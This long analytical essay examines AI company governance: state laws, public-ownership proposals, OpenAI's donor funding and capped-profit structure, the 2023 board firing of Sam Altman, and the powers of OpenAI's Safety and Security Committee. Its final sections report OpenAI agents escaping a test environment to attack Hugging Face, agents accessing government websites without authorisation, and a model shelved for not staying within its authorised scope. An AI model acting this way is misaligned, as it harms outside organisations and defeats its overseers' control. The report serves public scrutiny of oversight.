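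A law that enforces whatever companies promise gives them a reason to promise less, so legislators would have to set the requirements themselves. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties for breaking it. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a new document, narrower than its existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits to working with outside testers in the older framework, but in the new one, which carries penalties, it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

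Some critics would rather have governments build AI. They usually cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together, as the model to follow. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released a language model called Apertus, with its training data and methods open to inspection. It was well behind the most capable models, so it remains unclear whether any government would pay for a laboratory that could keep up.

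Public ownership became a serious proposal in the summer of 2026. The Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had offered the US government between 1% and 5% of its shares. The shares would go into a public wealth fund that pays benefits to citizens, and other AI companies would contribute similar stakes. The Next Web (2026) calculated that 5% of OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary, and Tom's Hardware reported that none of the other companies had said it would take part.

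Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a much tougher bill on 2 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and the government would use its votes to put people on their boards (The Next Web compares the two plans). His office estimated that the fund would hold $7 trillion and pay every American $1,000 a year, a total annual payout of roughly 5%. At that rate, OpenAI's 5% alone would pay each American about $6 a year.

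The difference in votes matters more to the democratic objection than the difference in money. A 5% holder collects income but decides almost nothing, particularly at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints every director. Sanders's plan would give elected officials real influence over the companies. Both plans would also give the government a financial reason to allow model releases. If delaying a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with 5% of the shares would lose more than $4 billion on paper, and one with half would lose over $40 billion. Axios raised this conflict of interest about the 5% stake. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post, calls the offer a bad bargain with perverse incentives.

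Citizens' assemblies would involve the public in decisions about AI. Organisers pick members by lottery, much like a jury, and the members hear evidence and debate it before making recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an experimental version of Claude. This was a survey rather than an assembly, and Anthropic chose the question and could have ignored the answers. An assembly would meet the objection only if someone had to act on its conclusions, or at least explain publicly why they hadn't.

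### Whether governments would do better

Governments can be captured by the industries they regulate, and they have military reasons to race. The Manhattan Project, which Altman took as a model in 2015, was a public programme, but voters didn't know it was building the atomic bomb. A 1945 petition by some of its scientists failed to prevent the bomb's use on cities. Public funding evidently doesn't guarantee that the public decides. Even the commission's convener, Daniel Zingale, told Newsday that AI was too important to entrust to "the private sector or even the government sector".

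Trust in government also seems to depend on who is in office. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. This is a reason to spread authority among courts, legislatures and independent regulators, not to leave it with founders, whom a change of government cannot remove.

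Lawmaking is also slow. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the release of ChatGPT forced legislators to rework the rules on general-purpose models before the Act passed in 2024. The US House was in recess until November 2026 even as three-quarters of Americans worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). This slowness is a good reason for companies to adopt interim safeguards, but a weaker reason for them to keep the final say, especially if they helped cause the delay.

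Founders reply that they have asked for regulation. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. But TIME reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European AI Act, arguing in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans, because it wanted federal rules instead. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

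Congress hadn't passed a national AI law, so blocking state laws would have left American developers with very few binding rules, though one national law may well be better than fifty state laws. OpenAI's lobbying up to 2025 fits poorly with what Altman asked for in 2023.

Anthropic's record is closer to its public statements. It asked California legislators to weaken SB 1047 by removing the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 and endorsed SB 53 that September. SB 53 mostly requires transparency, though, which is a small burden for a company that already publishes its safety policies. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have covered xAI, but the governor vetoed the bill.

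Founders and their companies have also put money into elections, so they are helping to choose the legislators who are supposed to restrain them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has funded Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that backs candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

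## Whether charitable money can pay for frontier AI

Sam Altman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only by switching to a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If he is right, any charity that wants to build frontier AI will eventually have to take on investors, and donors can fund only its early work. Elon Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI could have raised the money from donors. The lawsuit produced enough emails, private notes and accounts to test both claims, though each side selected its evidence to win the case.

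### What donors gave OpenAI

OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding at its launch but received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020, according to tax filings it cited in a court brief (OpenAI, 2025). Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofits' tax filings, lists the yearly totals.

| Year | Revenue of OpenAI's nonprofit | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
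| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $31.9 million | $3.3 million |

The fall in expenses in 2019 probably reflects OpenAI's decision to move its staff out of the charity and into a new company.

The best figure for Musk's contribution to OpenAI is about $38 million. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave that total in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, after the parties had exchanged evidence. It included quarterly gifts of $5 million, as well as $12.7 million for office rent. Musk gave the same total under oath, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Other figures are higher. Musk claimed in 2023 to have given $100 million. A March 2025 ruling referred to more than $44 million, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning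 Into For-Profit Entity* (2025), and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* still used roughly that figure after the trial.

That is about 29% of what OpenAI received through 2020, but his share was much larger at the start. He paid just under $10 million of it in rent after he left the board in February 2018, so he had given about $28 million by the time he left. That was roughly 60% of the $47 million the charity took in during 2016 and 2017.

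When Musk stopped his quarterly gifts in 2017, OpenAI had very little cash left. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, then covered salaries and operations, according to OpenAI (2024). The charity hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but got just under $50 million. techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a repost of trial coverage, lists the major donors, including the foundations of Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz, the video game developer Gabe Newell, Amazon's cloud business and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Altman said he personally gave $3.75 million in the early days.

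Even as a charity, OpenAI depended on one rich man. A donor who supplies most of the budget can threaten to leave just as a large investor can, and Musk did so during an argument about who would control the organisation.

### The cost estimates of 2017

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever explained to Musk why costs were about to jump. University laboratories could compete with Google before because a larger cluster of chips let researchers run more experiments but didn't make any single large experiment faster. Several groups had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, so the smallest cluster worth having was now 10 to 100 times larger.

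A month later he proposed expanding from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. He expected this to cost at most $12 million in hardware and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought the hardware for AGI could ultimately cost less than $10 billion. OpenAI published these emails in December 2024.

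A single rich donor could have paid for the first step, but the $10 billion would have been much harder to raise. According to Greg Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI released during the lawsuit, Musk predicted that donors who saw that number would "run to the hills". He complained that he had worked hard to win over Bill Gates, who hadn't even stopped by the office, and that people whose names were on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing.

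The same notes weaken the argument that OpenAI had already outgrown charitable funding. Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". OpenAI could still pay for the work it was ready to do, but its leaders worried about later years, when they expected to need billions of dollars and saw no donors who would provide them.

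### The dispute over control

According to OpenAI, Musk and his co-founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that the next step was a for-profit company, but they could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, hold most of the equity and appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would get one seat each. He planned to expand the board to 12 or more members as other investors joined. Until then his four directors would have outvoted the other three, and he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose on 15 September.

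Altman told the jury that Musk would not sign a contract to give up control later. By Altman's account, when the others asked Musk who would take over if he died, Musk said that perhaps he should pass control to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive, so Sutskever and Brockman were in effect deciding whom to trust with the technology. On 20 September they sent both men an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They warned Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and said they had founded OpenAI partly to stop anyone from becoming a dictator by controlling AGI. They also distrusted Altman, because they couldn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. They asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how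 it fitted with his political goals.

They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from objecting to Musk's terms sooner. That month Brockman asked himself in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A for-profit company appealed to them partly because it could make them money, as well as pay for the computing power they needed.

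Musk broke off the talks within minutes of the email. He told the others to leave or carry on as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. He later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could pay for it. Brockman ranked the remaining options in his November notes: a public benefit corporation with acceptable control, then a nonprofit with plenty of funding, then quitting to do something else. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 to raise $10 billion by selling digital coins, but changed his mind within weeks. He resigned from the board in February. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

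OpenAI spent little time testing whether donors would pay for frontier AI. In July 2017, before anyone had tried to raise the larger sums, Brockman sketched a plan to end the nonprofit phase that year and have a for-profit company take over in 2018. In January 2018 he reported that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. According to the judge's order, Altman was describing a new commercial venture to Microsoft by March, a few weeks after Musk left. Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it.

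No court has decided whether Musk's or OpenAI's account of these events is fairer. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict.

### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership whose investors would share in its profits but leave its management to the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit stated in its *Form 990* tax filing that it had created the partnership to rapidly increase investment in computing and talent.

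Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those directors could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed multiple. OpenAI set that multiple at 100 for the first round of investors and expected to set lower multiples later. Any returns above these limits would go to the nonprofit.

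Suppose somebody invested $1 billion in OpenAI under the original cap, which limited returns to 100 times the investment. If the investor's share of the profits came to $60 billion, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $150 billion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $50 billion. Very few investments return close to 100 times the original stake, so the cap would matter only if AI became as profitable as OpenAI's founders thought it might.

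Microsoft accepted tighter limits. Its first $1 billion, in July 2019, gave it rights to up to $20 billion in profits. The cap was $12 billion for the $2 billion it added in 2021, and initially $60 billion for the $10 billion it promised in January 2023. That last cap was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, which would have doubled it in about four years and made it much less restrictive for a patient investor than it appeared.

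The 2025 restructuring removed the caps and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company. Which arrangement would give the charity more money depends on how much the company is eventually worth. The comparison below rests on four assumptions:

- The capped claims of all investors and employees add up to exactly $250 billion. An OpenAI witness testified only that the total was "north of" that figure.
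- The company pays out its whole value, and the nonprofit gets nothing until it has satisfied those claims.
- The 26% stake never shrinks as the company issues new shares.
- Taxes, debts, delays and the nonprofit's right to additional shares make no difference.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's money under the caps | Nonprofit's money with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
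| $852 billion (the March 2026 valuation) | $602 billion | $222 billion |

On these assumptions, once the company is worth more than $250 billion, the charity would collect all of each additional dollar under the caps, but only 26 cents of it under the new arrangement. The caps are therefore better for the charity if the company is worth more than about $338 billion.

The first assumption is the weakest. OpenAI kept raising money, and each new capped investment would have put another claim ahead of the nonprofit's. If the caps had grown to more than about $630 billion in total, the 26% stake would be worth more than the nonprofit's original claim, even at the March valuation. The nonprofit would also have been paid last, possibly after decades, whereas it can sell shares much sooner. Under the original design, the public would have received a great deal if OpenAI became one of the most profitable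 companies in history, but could easily have received nothing if OpenAI was only a great success by ordinary standards.

### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind's founders took a large company's money earlier and kept less control. They sold the laboratory to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They asked Google to keep their technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board to oversee it. Google agreed but never published the board members' names, and outsiders have had no way to tell whether the board influenced any decision.

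DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for legal independence within Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. But Google was paying for the work. In 2019 DeepMind lost about £477 million, more than ten times what OpenAI's charity had spent in 2018, and Alphabet wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it. Google refused the request for independence, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team.

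DeepMind's losses support Altman's claim that serious competition with Google would cost far more than OpenAI's donors were giving. They also help explain why the talks over DeepMind's independence failed. By then, the founders had already sold the company and needed the buyer to cover losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. OpenAI settled control before it took Microsoft's first billion, so its nonprofit kept the right to govern the new company. A laboratory that needs commercial capital can still bargain over control, but it has far more leverage before it takes the money.

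### Laboratories that stayed nonprofit

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014 and supported it until he died in 2018, after which his estate continued to fund it. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia committed a further $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, for Ai2 to build open models for scientists. Although its founder was one of the richest in the field, Ai2 now also draws on money from taxpayers and from a company that profits when people train AI.

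Ai2 publishes its Olmo language models with their training data and code, which hardly any company does, so outside researchers can trace what a model does back to the text it was trained on. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, had up to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ai2 estimated that the computing for the largest version would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices. Charities could easily pay that, but the model was much less capable than the strongest commercial systems of the time.

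Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences. He expected this to pay for roughly 18 months of research. LawZero is developing what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could monitor an AI agent and block an action if the chance of harm was too high.

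Bengio told The Guardian that LawZero's monitor would have to be at least as smart as the agent it monitored. He hoped that a small demonstration would persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for a frontier-scale version. OpenAI's founders were in a similar position in 2017, with promising results from a small budget and a plan that needed a much larger one. LawZero may be able to stay a charity if a government pays for the next stage, or companies adopt its method and pay for the computing themselves.

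Both laboratories have far less funding than a frontier company. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to the prospectus that thezvi quotes. That is more than 900 times Ai2's five-year award and about 4,700 times LawZero's starting money. It is also nearly a quarter of the roughly $592 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2024.

### Was commercial capital necessary?

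At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged Altman on this point, noting that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was referring to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company. But that stake came from commercial success, and much of it exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out. OpenAI did not need $200 billion in donations to keep going in 2019.

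Molo's figure is much closer to what the decisive years cost. Microsoft had invested $3 billion by March 2021, and agreed to its next $10 billion only after ChatGPT came out. A few individuals could have given $3 billion. Musk, for example, agreed to pay $44 billion for Twitter in 2022. But there is little sign that any of them would have. OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got half of it. Unlike Stanford, it had not had more than a century to cultivate donors.

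Anthropic's accounts complicate the argument about scale. The company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9.4 billion of what it raised. Revenue from customers had covered most of its other spending. Nonprofits can legally charge customers too, which suggests that a charity with $10 billion in gifts and a popular product might have got quite far in developing frontier AI.

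It would have faced two serious disadvantages, though, in hiring and in securing computing capacity. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which saves cash, and a nonprofit has no shares to offer. This mattered even before computing costs rose sharply. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing recruits "pretty much only" over pay. Anthropic has also signed cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion. Suppliers are probably more willing to reserve that much capacity for a company that can sell more shares if it runs short of money. A charity can borrow, but lenders would want to know who would cover the losses if customers left.

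Charity has paid for useful research and open models, but no frontier model is known to have been funded by charity alone. By the early 2020s, a laboratory determined to match Google, and later Anthropic, very probably needed commercial capital, though trying to match them was still a choice. The best-funded developers set the frontier, so each laboratory that raises more money to stay there also makes it more expensive for the others to keep up.

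In 2018, OpenAI missed its fundraising goal by half, but its revenue still covered 97% of its expenses. Donors were already paying for a laboratory of about 100 people, though OpenAI's leaders wanted a much bigger one. Someone who puts more value on safety research, open models or independent testing can cite these accounts as evidence that donations were enough, but anyone who accepts the claim in OpenAI's Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge will think its founders had to turn to investors.

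## Whether a nonprofit board can overrule the company it controls

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its control over the business to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but he had his job back five days later. Since the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has also had the narrower power to stop the company from releasing a model. The committee has used its authority without known resistance. But OpenAI's worst safety failure happened months before any release, and nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the warning signs.

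### The dismissal and the five days that followed

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives, namely Altman, Greg Brockman, who was its president and also chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three more directors had left earlier that year, and the remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. Four votes were therefore enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive, and Sutskever voted with the three outside directors to do so.

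On paper, the board's position was very strong. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat, and no investor could remove a director. OpenAI advised investors in its operating agreement to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On Friday 17 November the four directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and they removed Brockman as chair. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, but they gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

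Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that night. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances or safety practices. By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

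By Monday evening, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. The signers warned that they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, after writing that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation early that year. The employees would get that price only if the sale went ahead, and few investors would pay it for a company whose staff were leaving.

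The directors gave in on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive and agreed to an outside investigation, but he did not regain his board seat until the following March. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a director.

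### What the people involved have said since

Toner gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, Altman controlled much of the information the directors received, even though they had full legal authority over him.

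Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared that Altman would find a way to suppress it. He had wanted Altman gone for at least a year but waited until the majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He conceded that the board had been inexperienced and had rushed the process.

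Witnesses at the 2026 trial supported the board's stated reason in general terms. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI* reports that several former colleagues and insiders described Altman as untruthful. But the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it made no finding about Altman's honesty.

Altman has accepted some of the blame. In January 2025 he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He had earlier said he should have shown more grace in a dispute with a director he believed was harming OpenAI. Taylor and Summers, his supporters on the new board, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that they had found him highly forthcoming, though they had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back.

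The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not a full report. The summary said the lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

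WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its development. In November 2023, the directors were trying to remove a chief executive whose word they no longer trusted. That may be harder for a board than delaying a release, but it is also more basic, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them will struggle to judge any release.

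### Why legal control was not enough

The board had legal control of OpenAI, but much of the company's value lay in employees who could leave. California law voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's researchers could have started at Microsoft within days. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held broad rights to use its technology. Nadella boasted that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them" and could carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

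Suppose, for illustration, that the directors score the mission's prospects at 100 under a new chief executive with the staff intact, 70 if Altman stays, and 10 if most of the staff leave for Microsoft. Dismissing him makes sense only if the chance of a walkout is below one in three, because at one in three the expected score is also 70 (two thirds of 100 plus a third of 10). On Friday the directors evidently thought the chance was low, but by Monday evening more than nine in ten employees had signed the letter.

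The calculation changes if an OpenAI without its staff isn't such a bad outcome. According to the staff letter, the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something to that effect. Someone who thinks the AI race is the main danger might score an empty OpenAI at 60, because its collapse would slow everybody down, and could then accept a 75% chance of a walkout. Microsoft's offer undermined this reasoning, because the same researchers would have carried on with much the same work at a company that no charity controlled.

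Sutskever also testified that the directors discussed a merger that weekend which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He opposed it, but other directors were more supportive. The merger did not go ahead after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Even if the companies had agreed on terms, the staff could have refused to work for the new leaders.

The directors caused some of their own difficulties. They kept the plan secret because, as Toner explained, they thought Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. Secrecy gave him no time to organise beforehand, but it also meant that no major investor or senior manager was ready to defend the decision. The directors then explained themselves in one vague sentence, so employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. The directors had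 no permanent successor ready, and their first interim chief executive lasted two days. The pending share sale made the timing even worse.

A better-prepared board might have won. If it had published its evidence and named a respected successor on the Friday, fewer employees would probably have signed the letter. The letter didn't commit anyone to resigning, and some employees later told reporters that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft. The directors gave in before anyone carried out the threat, so the episode doesn't show how many people would have left.

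Almost any board of a frontier laboratory would face other problems too. Competitors want to hire the laboratory's researchers, who are scarce and usually own shares, and outsiders can withhold the computing power and capital it needs. Directors can't forbid a walkout, but they can make one less likely by preparing well.

This suggests that a board has more freedom over smaller decisions. If it delays a model by a month, employees keep their jobs, shares and chief executive, so hardly anyone will resign.

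### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the committee became an independent body under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder lists its other members then as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

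The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee a committee of the OpenAI Foundation and put its authority in writing. The Delaware agreement, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, lets the committee require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's "applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

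Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an Associated Press interview from November 2025, reports that he can attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information the board receives about safety decisions. The committee's other three members sat on both boards at the time. Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the ability "to request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether the committee had ever used these powers.

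Kolter was more forthcoming under oath at the Musk trial in May 2026, where he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its questions and requests for data before a final review had also led to delays in many other cases. According to Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review, which cites the transcript, Kolter also said nobody pushed back when the committee exercised its authority.

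This is the best available evidence that the nonprofit can affect what the company does, but it is hard to interpret. The lack of pushback may mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that caused little disruption. Kolter didn't say which models were delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI had to fix. The committee's power to require a halt will matter most when the company wants to refuse, and no such refusal is publicly known.

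The limits of that power are also unclear. The committee's right to approve the company's actions comes from a contract that OpenAI has not published, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, but the strongest remedy named in the agreements is halting a release. Whether the committee could order the company to stop a training run or an internal test depends on how broadly the contract defines safeguards.

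### The attack on Hugging Face

The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their containment environment during an internal test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an unreleased model carried out most of the attack, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. A veto over releases could not have prevented the attack, because nobody had proposed releasing the model.

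OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier:

- By 26 May, models in testing had reached the open internet, and an internal team noticed.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

The attack came within a week of the restart. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. OpenAI later admitted that one of its main monitoring systems had not been running on these evaluations. It also acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

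*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent to Altman in October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

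Nobody has said publicly whether these warnings, or the escape in May, reached the committee. It would be unreasonable to expect four part-time directors to supervise individual tests, but a board can decide which kinds of incident managers must report to it immediately. A model getting out of its test environment and onto the internet seems an obvious candidate. If OpenAI had such a rule, either somebody broke it or the committee knew and the tests continued anyway. If it had no such rule, the committee had left a large gap in its oversight.

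Kolter's testimony may help explain the gap. He described the committee asking for information before a final review of a model, so it would mostly see models that are nearly ready for customers. In this case, the danger had appeared in the research environment about two months before the attack.

The committee's role after the attack is a little clearer. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI was carrying out its review with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI published the resulting technical report in August and was frank in it about several of its own mistakes. The public still doesn't know what, if anything, the committee changed in the review.

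California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the company's culture. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta is suing the Foundation as well as the company, so he evidently thinks the overseer shares responsibility.

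OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is a fair point about the technology, as Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests that year. But it doesn't answer the charge about governance, because OpenAI had a committee with written authority over safety, which was supposed to make it better than its competitors at catching such problems.

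### The training pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI slowed down after the attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

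A broader pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. On 28 September it also confirmed that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

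Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she describes a trade-off between models that give up too easily and models that persist but may do things nobody authorised. Astra gave up less easily than earlier models.

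Despite fierce competition, OpenAI gave up a product launch because the product wasn't safe enough, as the founders of leading AI companies had always said they would. Tom Duff Gordon, one of OpenAI's policy executives, told British MPs that the decision was evidence that "we are not racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Toner also thought taking extra time was a good decision, but in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she asked whether the public could trust any of the leading companies to act safely with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

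It is much less clear that the nonprofit had anything to do with these decisions.

| Decision | Reason OpenAI gave | Committee's publicly reported part |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays, before May 2026 | None published | Requested both |
| Review of the Hugging Face attack, from July | To learn from an unprecedented incident | Oversight, according to OpenAI |
| Two-week pause in some training, August | To meet higher standards for internal testing | None reported |
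| Pause in training the most advanced models, September | To put additional safeguards in place | None reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September | The model did not stay reliably within its scope | None reported |

The committee may well have pressed for all three of the later decisions in private, since it keeps its proceedings confidential. But OpenAI's managers had strong reasons of their own to slow down. They had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, several investigations were under way, and Altman had publicly agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. A pause that managers choose shows that they can be cautious under pressure, but it isn't evidence that a board could have forced them to pause.

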